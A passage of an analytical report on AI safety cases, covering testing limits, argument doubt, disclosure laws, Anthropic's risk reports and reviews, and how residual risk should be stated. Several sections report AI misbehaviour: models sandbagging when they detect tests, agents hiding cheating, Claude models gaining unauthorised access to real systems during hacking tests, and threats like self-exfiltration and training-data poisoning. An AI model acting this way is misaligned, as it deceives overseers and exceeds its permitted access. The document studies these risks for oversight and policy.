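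In other industries, engineers can claim more than testing alone would support because they start with good reasons to trust the design. Suppose they are 95% sure that a control program has no critical faults, and it then runs for 1,000 hours without failing. By Bloomfield and Rushby's reasoning, they can expect about another 10,000 hours without a critical failure. Even under the worst assumption about how often a remaining fault would cause failures, the chance of a critical failure in that time is only about 4%. AI developers train their models and cannot inspect a design in the same way, so they have much less basis for starting with 95% confidence.

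### Where AI breaks the assumptions

The 3/*n* rule works only if the trials are independent, resemble real use and involve the same system that people will use. It also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as outside them. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of underperforming on purpose. By 2026 Kaur could cite evidence that models can do this when they detect a test, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to hide their cheating.

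Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 trials but recognises 95% of them as tests. Only the other 150 trials show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, so the upper bound on its rate of dangerous answers in that situation is 1 in 50, not 1 in 1,000. Testers can't make this correction if they can't tell which trials the model recognised. If it recognises every test, running more of them will not help.

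Real use also differs from testing. A test made up of a thousand rewordings of ten questions is closer to ten trials than to a thousand. Criminals change their approach until something works, which a fixed set of prompts does not reproduce. After release, outsiders may build tools that make the model more capable than it was during testing.

Tests cover only the routes to harm that somebody has thought of. At several points in the template, the developer has to claim that a list is complete. For example, the template gives two reasons why a test might understate a model's ability, careless testing and deliberate underperformance, and the developer has to assume there are no others. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about whether such lists are complete perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

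Even good results go out of date quickly. A developer that updates its model every month, or connects it to a new tool, cannot just add this month's trials to last month's. The old results count only if the change did not affect the relevant behaviour, and the developer needs a separate argument to show that. If the developer has made the model publicly downloadable, it cannot withdraw the copies if it later finds that the safety case was wrong.

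### When the argument itself is wrong

Each of these problems could make a safety case wrong even if its calculations are correct. Argument doubt is the probability that the reasoning or evidence behind a safety claim is itself flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that includes it. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

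P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Experts who calculate a risk usually report only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. Suppose a developer calculates this as 1 in 100,000. A regulator sees a 2% chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total is:

0.00001 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00021, or about 1 in 4,800

This is about 21 times the developer's figure, and 95% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the developer cut its own figure to 1 in a million, the total would still be about 1 in 5,000. Halving the doubt about the argument would cut the total to about 1 in 9,100. The regulator would therefore gain more from a good independent review than from a calculation that gives a lower figure.

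The hardest number to justify is the 1% chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, because it describes a situation that the developer has misunderstood. A regulator who can't defend any figure could assume the worst case, in which a failed argument always leads to catastrophe. If *x* is the probability that the argument fails and *y* is the claimed risk, the total risk is then *x* + *y* − *xy*, which in this example is just over 0.02, or about 1 in 50.

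| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 1 in 34,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 4,800 |
| 10% | About 1 in 500 |
| 100% | About 1 in 50 |

The last row is an upper bound rather than a realistic estimate, since many flawed arguments reach conclusions that happen to be true. Software engineers have studied how to use cautious figures like this. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argued in *Confidence* that assessors must quantify their confidence in a claim before they can judge the risk. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) worked on the mathematics in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*.

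An argument doubt of 2% is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results. Most of those errors were probably harmless, and scientific papers differ from safety cases. But serious mistakes also happen in heavily regulated industries. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

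If the argument behind a claimed risk of 1 in 100,000 is flawed, the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower. A developer might reply that the flaw could just as easily have overstated the risk, but Ord and colleagues accept this only for ordinary probabilities. Doubt about the argument matters much less to a witness who already puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, because that estimate could be too high by much more.

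A second argument can reduce the doubt if it is different enough from the first. If two arguments each have a 2% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.04%. But if both depend on the same tests, that chance could be as high as 2%. *R-BED* uses the same upper limit for pairs of safeguards unless there is evidence that they fail independently.

The formula also helps interpret an inability case, which in effect claims that the probability of harm is zero. All the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If a regulator is 95% confident in the case and estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is wrong, the risk is 1 in 2,000, even though the document contains no risk figure.

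### Estimating the risk of misuse

Some researchers prefer to put a probability in the top claim. Barrett and colleagues suggest claiming that the probability of cyber misuse causing more than a given amount of damage, or a given number of deaths, is at most a given percentage. They left the figures blank because they could not derive them from their analysis.

The researchers did try to estimate how likely the template's eight objections were to hold. They gave 50 copies of a small OpenAI model the roles of different experts, such as economist or policy analyst, and had them revise their answers over several rounds. The average estimates ranged from 62% to 73% for seven of the objections, but was 19% for the objection that a scheming model could hide its abilities despite further training. When the researchers repeated the process, the answers usually varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

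Simulating the panel with copies of one model makes the method repeatable, but the copies share the same gaps in knowledge, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The simulated panel was better calibrated than human forecasters on 100 questions with known answers, but nobody has a similar set of answers for objections to AI safety cases. The panel's estimates also concern whether an objection is valid, so a regulator can't convert them into the probability of an attack.

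*R-BED* divides the risk into the chance that a system fails and the chance that a failure leads to harm. This helps show what each safeguard does. For example, cutting a model off from the internet doesn't make it less likely to attempt an attack, but it does make an attempt less likely to hurt anyone. When there is little evidence, *R-BED* gives bounds instead of a single estimate.

Those bounds can be very wide because the uncertainties multiply. Suppose that between 10 and 100 people a year try to use an AI system for a serious attack, that it gives useful help to between 1% and 10% of them, and that between 1% and 10% of those it helps succeed. These invented figures imply anything from one attack in a thousand years to one a year. The extremes are less likely than the middle, because all three inputs would have to be at the same end of their ranges. But if the regulator's limit were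 one attack in a hundred years, the risk model could not show whether the system met it, though it could still show which input most needs better evidence.

### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but neglected much of the practice behind it. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and bird-strike testing is only one of many checks. AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because the developer could not find anything wrong.

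Three researchers at the University of York want the safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system. It would record, for example, what the developer did about dangerous material in the training data. The developer would also keep a log of hazards, and a named "risk owner" would decide whether to accept any remaining risk.

They also found a gap in the hacking template. It uses monitoring and emergency plans as evidence that a system poses no risk of novel attacks, but has no argument connecting that evidence to the claim. A company with an excellent shutdown plan can still act too slowly to prevent an attack. The seven-day claim that Barrett and colleagues added supplies part of the missing argument, and their calculation shows how much could go wrong with it.

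Much of this criticism is fair, and better records of development would help with a problem that testing cannot solve. If a developer could show that it had kept detailed weapons information out of the training data, a regulator would have some reason to trust the model before seeing any test results. But engineers understand why a stronger fan blade survives a bird strike, and nobody can predict nearly as well what a change in training will do to a model, so the developer would still need tests to show that the change had worked. Feakins and colleagues mention a training method that, according to OpenAI and Apollo Research, cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A risk owner asked to accept the remainder would need to know whether the model had behaved better only because it recognised the test.

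Established practice also has trouble with the largest harms. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of human extinction appears infinite, so even a negligible chance of it appears to be an infinite risk. They think the ALARP principle eases this problem because it lets a developer stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they gained. But if the harm counts as infinite, no precaution can cost too much, and the developer could never stop. ALARP can work here only if somebody first decides how much cost is justified to reduce a small chance of extinction, and safety engineers have no special authority to make that decision.

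## What AI developers must file and how they word the risk that remains

Every safety case leaves some risk, and for advanced AI the developer usually decides whether to accept it. Laws in the European Union and California now require developers to explain that decision in writing, and New York will follow in January 2027. None of these laws requires developers to state a probability of catastrophe, and the companies' published reports mostly describe the remaining risk with words such as "low".

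### What the laws require

The EU AI Act tells developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The duty began in August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that ignore it, generally up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Act says little about how to describe what remains, so the detail is in the safety and security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused. A company that follows it works in four steps:

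1. It sets its acceptance criteria, usually as tiers of capability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
2. It estimates how probable and how severe each kind of harm is, in numbers or in words.
3. It compares the results with its criteria and leaves a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that people may get around.
4. It sends the Commission's AI Office a model report that justifies accepting the risk and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

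Suppose a company would refuse to release a model that let 40% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task. If its testers may have drawn out only three-quarters of the model's ability, a measured rate of 30% could mean a true rate of 40%, so the company should refuse release at a measured 30%. The Code calls for such a margin but lets the company choose its size. The public sees at most a summary of the model report.

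Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and how outsiders were involved in them. Developers must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risk from models they use internally. These summaries matter because some of the strongest models are never released to the public.

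SB 53 also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. It exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". If a sincere executive never looked at the test results, their statement might be in good faith but not reasonable. A literally true statement could also be misleading, such as a report of clean test results that leaves out how short the tests were.

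New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Developers in both states will have to describe their risks, but neither law sets a maximum level of risk.

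### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

California's law covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

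Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to mean something far larger than SB 53 does, such as a threat to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The company notes in a footnote that it deals with SB 53's definition in separate documents. The risk of the larger event can be "very low" while the risk of the smaller one is substantial. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, for instance, thought it more likely than not that an AI event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, but very unlikely that one would kill a tenth of humanity. A Californian legislator who reads "very low" in the February report could easily think it refers to the smaller event that SB 53 defines.

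### How companies word the judgement

Anthropic began with a practice run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that there was "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, one of the two internal reviewers, has publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. The two judgements don't conflict, because the pilot covered models in use in summer 2025 and Hubinger's figure covers whatever companies build later. But a committee that heard only one of them would get a very different impression depending on which it heard.

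Anthropic now publishes risk reports under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The latest is the *Risk Report* (2026) from August. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 updated some of that report's judgements on 1 September.

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead mainly reported which capability threshold a model had reached. In its August system card for GPT-5, OpenAI treated the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Google DeepMind reported in November that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the company's "critical capability levels".

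| Document | Judgement | Doubts disclosed | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Sabotage and known chemical or biological weapons: "very low but not negligible". Automated research: "very low". Novel weapons: "low" | "Substantial uncertainty" about novel weapons | METR reviewed the section on automated research |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Misalignment and automated research: "low" | Hidden abilities, sudden changes as models grow, models that recognise tests, dangerous behaviour that appears only in rare contexts | METR reviewed both sections |
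| Anthropic, September 2026 | Misalignment and automated research: "low". Model cannot yet replace rare weapons experts | "Some uncertainty" about the weapons judgement | METR tested the model |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 | "High" biological and chemical capability | No definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold | Outside groups tested the model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | No critical capability level reached | Model passed an early alert threshold for hacking | Outside groups tested the model |

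None of these headline judgements includes a probability. A capability threshold also differs from residual risk, because it is based on what a model could do and doesn't account for how well the safeguards work. A regulator who is told that GPT-5 has "High" biological capability therefore still doesn't know how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

The February report does give a number for the size of the harm. As an example of a very large effect, Anthropic describes sabotage that makes a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely than it would otherwise be. A 50% increase would raise a 10% chance to 15%. Two readers could both approve the report even if one took "very low" to mean a 1% chance of such sabotage and the other took it to mean 0.01%. In this example, the first would be accepting an extra 0.05 percentage points of catastrophe risk, which is four million expected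 deaths if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, while the second would be accepting 40,000.

In each case the company accepted the remaining risk on its own authority. Anthropic wrote in February that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because staying in business let it carry out potentially beneficial activities. That may be true, but the company counted its own survival among the benefits. American weapons programmes, by contrast, require more senior officials to accept more serious hazards.

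Anthropic also assesses the risk its systems add to what other developers already impose, and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The second assessment matters because ten companies could each truthfully say they added little risk, even if their combined risk was large. Similarly, a British factory that assessed 20 hazards separately could find each one within the legal limit even if their total exceeded it.

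### Why "very low" became "low"

The August change concerned misalignment, which roughly means a model acting on aims that a reasonable, fully informed person would object to. Anthropic explained in September that it had raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the individual claims in Anthropic's report pointed to "very low", and that the company chose "low" out of caution.

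A single word therefore now covers both likelihood and confidence. Someone who sees only "low" can't tell whether the danger grew or the evidence got worse. The February wording for novel weapons, low risk but with substantial uncertainty, stated the two separately.

The change was still justified. Suppose a catastrophe is almost impossible if the company's argument is sound and has a 2% chance if the argument is flawed. When the chance of a flaw rises from 1% to 5%, the total risk rises from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000, even though nobody has learned anything new about how the models would cause a catastrophe.

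The incidents gave good reason for more doubt. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the real internet. In July, a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case while gathering material for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others of similar severity.

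The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main model in the February report. In that report, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". The incident would not necessarily have changed that rating, since the model had been told that its targets were simulated. But the evidence existed when Anthropic published the report, and nobody had found it. Mowshowitz uses the incidents to question a central part of the August argument, that Anthropic would notice if its models behaved dangerously.

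A second gap affected the judgement on weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The February report, published during those months, had listed real-time filters among the protections that kept the risk very low.

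The February wording was honest if its writers did not know that the safeguard was partly missing. A California court considering a similar error would also have to ask whether a reasonable company would have checked. Whether or not the writers knew, the actual risk was higher than the argument implied, even if none of the 50,000 people wanted to make a weapon.

### How the August argument fits together

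The 186-page August report argues more formally about misalignment than about automated research and weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the report. The report divides misalignment into kinds the company knows about, unknown kinds that would appear across many situations, and unknown kinds that appear only in particular contexts. The risk from each kind is the chance that it exists, times the harm it would cause, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop.

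Anthropic calls unknown, severe and widespread misalignment "very unlikely" and bases this on four narrower claims. It uses "unlikely" in two of them, one based on earlier models and the other on tests for misalignment, and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two, which are both about training. Several pieces of moderate evidence can together provide strong evidence. For example, if experience with earlier models suggests a 20% chance and three further lines of evidence each halve the odds, the chance falls to about 3%. If all three share a weakness and together halve the odds only once, the chance falls to about 11%. One possible shared weakness is that a model can recognise when someone is testing it, which Anthropic lists as a limitation.

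The company also considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from widespread misalignment. Mowshowitz disagrees, because misalignment that escaped detection would probably get past the safeguards too. With invented figures, a 5% chance of such misalignment and a 60% chance of stopping the harm leave a 2% risk. If safeguards would work only 10% of the time against undetected misalignment, the risk is 4.5%. The objection is strong, since the company can multiply the two figures only if it estimates the second on the assumption that widespread misalignment exists and has gone undetected.

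The report also claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient". It lists eight routes to disaster, such as a model copying itself out of the company or poisoning the training data of its successors. Mowshowitz considers the list useful but argues that defending against these eight dangers is weak evidence of protection against dangers nobody has thought of. The incidents at OpenAI in July support this. In his view, most of the harm there was incidental, and the August report's threat model covers only intentional harm.

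The August report includes Claude's review of the report's argument. According to Mowshowitz, the review includes the concern that a company that knows what it will measure may end up training its models to do well on that measurement. The review can't count as independent scrutiny because Claude belongs to the model family under assessment, but publishing the objection is better than leaving it out.

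### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the pilot, when it received an unredacted draft. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had generally represented its evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its verdict of "very low", and criticised the rigour of the overall argument. These criticisms don't show that the risk was high, only that readers had no good reason to be as sure as the company was.

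The terms of a review affect how much readers can learn from it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They disclosed all of this at the top of the review, which is good practice. But a veto makes a series of published reviews hard to interpret, because if a company blocked the four harshest of ten, readers would see only the six milder ones and think reviewers agreed.

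By November, METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic shared extensive private data. It could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to make people prepare before the risk becomes high. They may not prepare, however, if the company concludes that its models haven't crossed it.

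Anthropic had also changed two of its thresholds, and the August report lists the new wording for automated research and novel weapons. Mowshowitz finds the research threshold harder to understand than before. He objects that the weapons threshold now depends only on whether a model can replace scarce human experts, which leaves out other ways it might help. He expects AI companies to alter or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. NASA did something like this when it decided that a cracked turbine blade no longer counted as a failure. Unlike NASA's managers, Anthropic disclosed the change in the document that relied on it, so reviewers could object.

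The dispute continued with the next model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts Anthropic's judgements that the misalignment risk is low and that the model falls short of the higher threshold for biological weapons. It rejects the company's decision that the model does not trigger the threshold for automated research, because METR had just estimated that AI was making the company's research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast.

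Mowshowitz's complaint about the biology results is more useful to a regulator. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, but no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He asks what higher figure would have triggered the threshold. Unless the company sets that figure in advance, it can publish its measurements and then decide what they mean.

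Anthropic responded to some of the criticism in April by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The trust did not request a review of the August report, but METR reviewed two sections of it.

Mowshowitz disputes several claims in the August report and had been sceptical of such reports. But his view of Anthropic improved slightly because this one disclosed alarming facts that the company could have withheld.

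### The Commons committee's answer

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, argues that companies should not be making these decisions alone. It says that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The report identifies ten gaps in British AI law, and three of them concern what companies say about remaining risk:

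- **Acceptable risk.** Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, so a company that calls its risk "low" is measuring it against its own standard.
- **Independent verification.** Nobody has to check a company's safety claims.
- **Evidence before release.** A company does not have to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

The AI Security Institute currently depends on companies' cooperation to test their models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that this does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. If the institute thought a model posed a serious risk and the developer called the risk "very low", the developer could still release the model. The committee therefore also wants legal powers to obtain access to models and to restrict or halt their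 use.

Defining acceptable risk will be the hardest of the three. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are and how likely they are. British nuclear regulators could set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year because engineers could estimate whether a plant met it. If a minister set the same limit for AI, companies would file reports claiming to meet it on evidence nobody could check. Parliament could instead define which harms matter and what evidence a company must provide, and tighten the standard as measurement improves.

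In its report, the committee also gives an economic reason to act. It cites estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argues that people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. Companies that want customers may also want people to trust AI, but trust can come from reassurance that later turns out to be wrong.

### What pushes companies towards candour, and away from it

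A company that writes "our model could help someone attack a power grid" creates evidence that it foresaw the harm, and anyone who later sues over such an attack will quote the sentence. If the company writes nothing and its staff knew of the risk, the plaintiff will accuse it of concealment. The safest text for the company is a vague word such as "low" with a long list of limitations. No single disaster would prove "low" false, and the list shows that the company gave a warning.

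California's ban on misleading statements has a similar effect. It is easiest to enforce against claims that can be checked, such as a claim that filters run on all traffic, and hardest against an overall judgement of risk. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to publish fewer facts and more judgements, even though facts are more useful to outsiders. The good-faith exemption reduces this pressure by protecting companies that make reasonable mistakes.

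Investors are another audience for risk disclosures. American securities law penalises companies that mislead investors about important facts, and requires those that offer shares to the public to describe their main risks in a prospectus. This can bring out dangers that a company would not volunteer at a hearing. But companies often respond by listing everything that could go wrong without saying which risks worry them most. They also have a reason to leave out a frightening estimate, because it could lower their share price.

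Consumer-protection law makes it riskier for a company to describe a risk one way in public and another in private. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. An investigator who found an internal estimate of 5% for a risk the company publicly called "very low" could use the mismatch as early evidence for a case. A company can avoid that mismatch by publishing the 5% or by telling its staff not to write estimates down. The second option is easier, but it would leave the company knowing less about its own risks.

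Press coverage can harm a company for being candid more quickly than any court can. Anthropic itself disclosed the gap in its weapons filters, and the press turned the disclosure into a headline about 133 million unfiltered chats. A competitor that had the same gap but never looked for it, or never mentioned it, would have avoided that headline. Voluntary reporting will always penalise the more open company in this way, which is an argument for requiring all developers to report the same things.

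Congress was considering three major proposals that would go further than the state laws by letting the federal government block dangerous models, but none had passed by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without setting binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so an official who could not tell what a developer meant by "low" risk could ask before the release.

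## How an AI safety case should state residual risk

An official with the power to block an AI model needs a rule for how much remaining risk is too much. In October 2026, Anthropic sent American lawmakers a draft bill. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model found to pose a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The reported wording sets a threshold for the size of the harm but not for its probability, and almost any capable model poses some risk of harm on that scale. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

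### Three rules for acceptable risk

One proposal, described in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), is that releasing a model must not raise the chance of a stated harm by more than a stated numerical amount. This rule directly addresses harm, which is what the public cares about, and it fixes the limit in advance, so a company can't see its own result and then decide that it is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a company that states no limit still operates with one. The assessment gave one developer 4% for how it set its risk tolerance, partly because the developer ruled out "severe harm" without defining it.

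Nobody has yet supplied the numerical risk threshold for AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define intolerable risk, and 27 countries and the EU said they would do so before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. That month, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) called for "good, not perfect" thresholds with safety margins, but declined to specify likelihoods. In August, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found it still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate. *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) would have national authorities check that a company's assessment puts the risk of major harm below "authorized levels", but does not specify those levels.

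Other industries don't offer an obvious figure to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on the chance of accidents that kill 1,000 people. British regulators consider a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. Swiss regulators set the limit for tunnels and fixed installations at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

The main objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can estimate AI risks reliably enough to apply one. Koessler and colleagues largely accept this. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help decide which abilities would be too dangerous, and then base their decisions mainly on tests for those abilities. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits.

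Most leading developers already use the second proposal, capability thresholds. A company can test whether a model helps a novice through a laboratory procedure, but not how many terrorists will try to use the model. The drawback is that the same capability can pose very different risks. A model that only 50 vetted laboratories can use is less dangerous than an identical one that anybody can download, yet both cross the same threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that developers often leave out the safety margins that the EU's Code of Practice calls for. Developers also choose their own thresholds, whereas in aviation the American regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

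The third proposal would require developers to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), even when it is already below a set limit. Nobody would have to know in advance what level is safe. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the principle to complex models, including deep neural networks, and warns that too much pessimism would block useful technology, while too much optimism would make catastrophic failures more likely. The developer would decide which precautions to take, and a regulator would judge whether they were enough.

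But ALARP compares costs with benefits, so it needs the same uncertain estimates as a numerical limit. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 1,000 people and a developer values preventing each death at £2 million. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000, eliminating the risk is worth £20,000 a year. If the chance is 1 in 4,800, eliminating it is worth about £420,000 a year. At that same chance, a catastrophe that would kill a million people raises the figure to about £420 million. The duty could therefore require almost nothing or an enormous effort, depending on figures that the developer supplies.

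A legislature could combine the three rules by setting a limit on risk that no developer may exceed, requiring developers to reduce risk further below that limit, and using capability tests to trigger precautions early. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) sensibly suggests that companies estimate probabilities where they can, as they may be able to for cyberattacks, use scenarios where those estimates would be too uncertain, and rely on capabilities where neither method works. Whichever rule a legislature chooses, officials will need to know how likely the harm is, what the developer tested and which precautions it rejected.

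### How a developer works down to the residual risk

Feakins and colleagues describe how a developer could document residual risk, using a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as an example.

1. The developer tries to remove the hazard. The model learned about these weapons from its training data, and there is too much of that data to remove every relevant passage.
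2. It makes harm less likely by using human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Some people will still get round the refusals.
3. It adds a safeguard against the requests that get through, such as training the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.
4. It records each step it took and the risk that remains.
5. A named "risk owner" either accepts that risk or spends more to reduce it.

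Writing these steps down makes the developer check whether it has missed one and gives outsiders a record to question. It also reveals side effects. For example, training on human feedback can make a model more likely to flatter its users, so the risk owner has to decide whether to accept that too.

However, the example omits the most important information, which is how much risk remains after the safeguards it lists against weapons misuse. A risk owner who signed that record could be accepting a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million chance of disaster.

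### What the statement should contain

A developer could fill this gap by opening the safety case with a residual-risk statement of one or two pages. It should contain ten things.

1. **The harm, the use and the period.** A narrower definition produces a smaller number. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The period matters too. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would fit companies' yearly planning, but note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop. The statement should therefore cover later attacks that relied on help the model gave during the year.
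2. **A likelihood or range.** An official can't compare "low" with a limit. The EU's Code accepts either "unlikely" or a percentage range, and only the range allows that comparison. The figure should also be absolute, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.
3. **Confidence, stated separately.** Barrett and colleagues point out that a stronger safety claim may deserve less confidence. Without a separate rating, a developer could make a very strong claim and hide how weak the support for it is.
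4. **The chance that the argument is wrong.** For very small risks, this possibility can account for most of the total.
5. **The main doubts, in order of weight.** A long unsorted list can bury the doubt that matters most. An ordered one tells a regulator what to investigate first.
6. **Dissent.** An average hides a reviewer who expects something much worse, and that reviewer may have noticed a real flaw.
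7. **Reductions considered and rejected.** Nobody can judge whether a developer has done enough without knowing what else it could have done.
8. **The person who accepts the risk.** People are likely to read a document more carefully if they have to answer for it by name.
9. **Evidence that would reopen the decision.** A developer that chooses this evidence in advance will find it harder to explain away a bad result later.
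10. **An expiry date.** Developers change their models often, and attackers learn. Without a date, an old judgement stays in force until somebody objects.

The developer should also say whether its estimate of residual risk includes help that rival models already give. If every company excludes that help, the total risk can rise unnoticed, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic.

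### A worked example

Kestrel is a hypothetical AI model that helps people with laboratory work, among other things. Its developer wants to offer it to the public throughout 2027 and tells the regulator: "After extensive testing, we judge that the risk of biological misuse is low."

If a safety case says only that the residual risk of an attack is "low", the regulator can't tell how large an attack the developer had in mind, whether "low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, or whether anyone at the company disagreed. The claim would also be hard to prove wrong, even after an attack.

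To write a better statement, the developer first splits the route to an attack into steps. All the figures here are invented.

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that seriously try to use Kestrel for a mass attack in a year | 2 | Advice from security officials |
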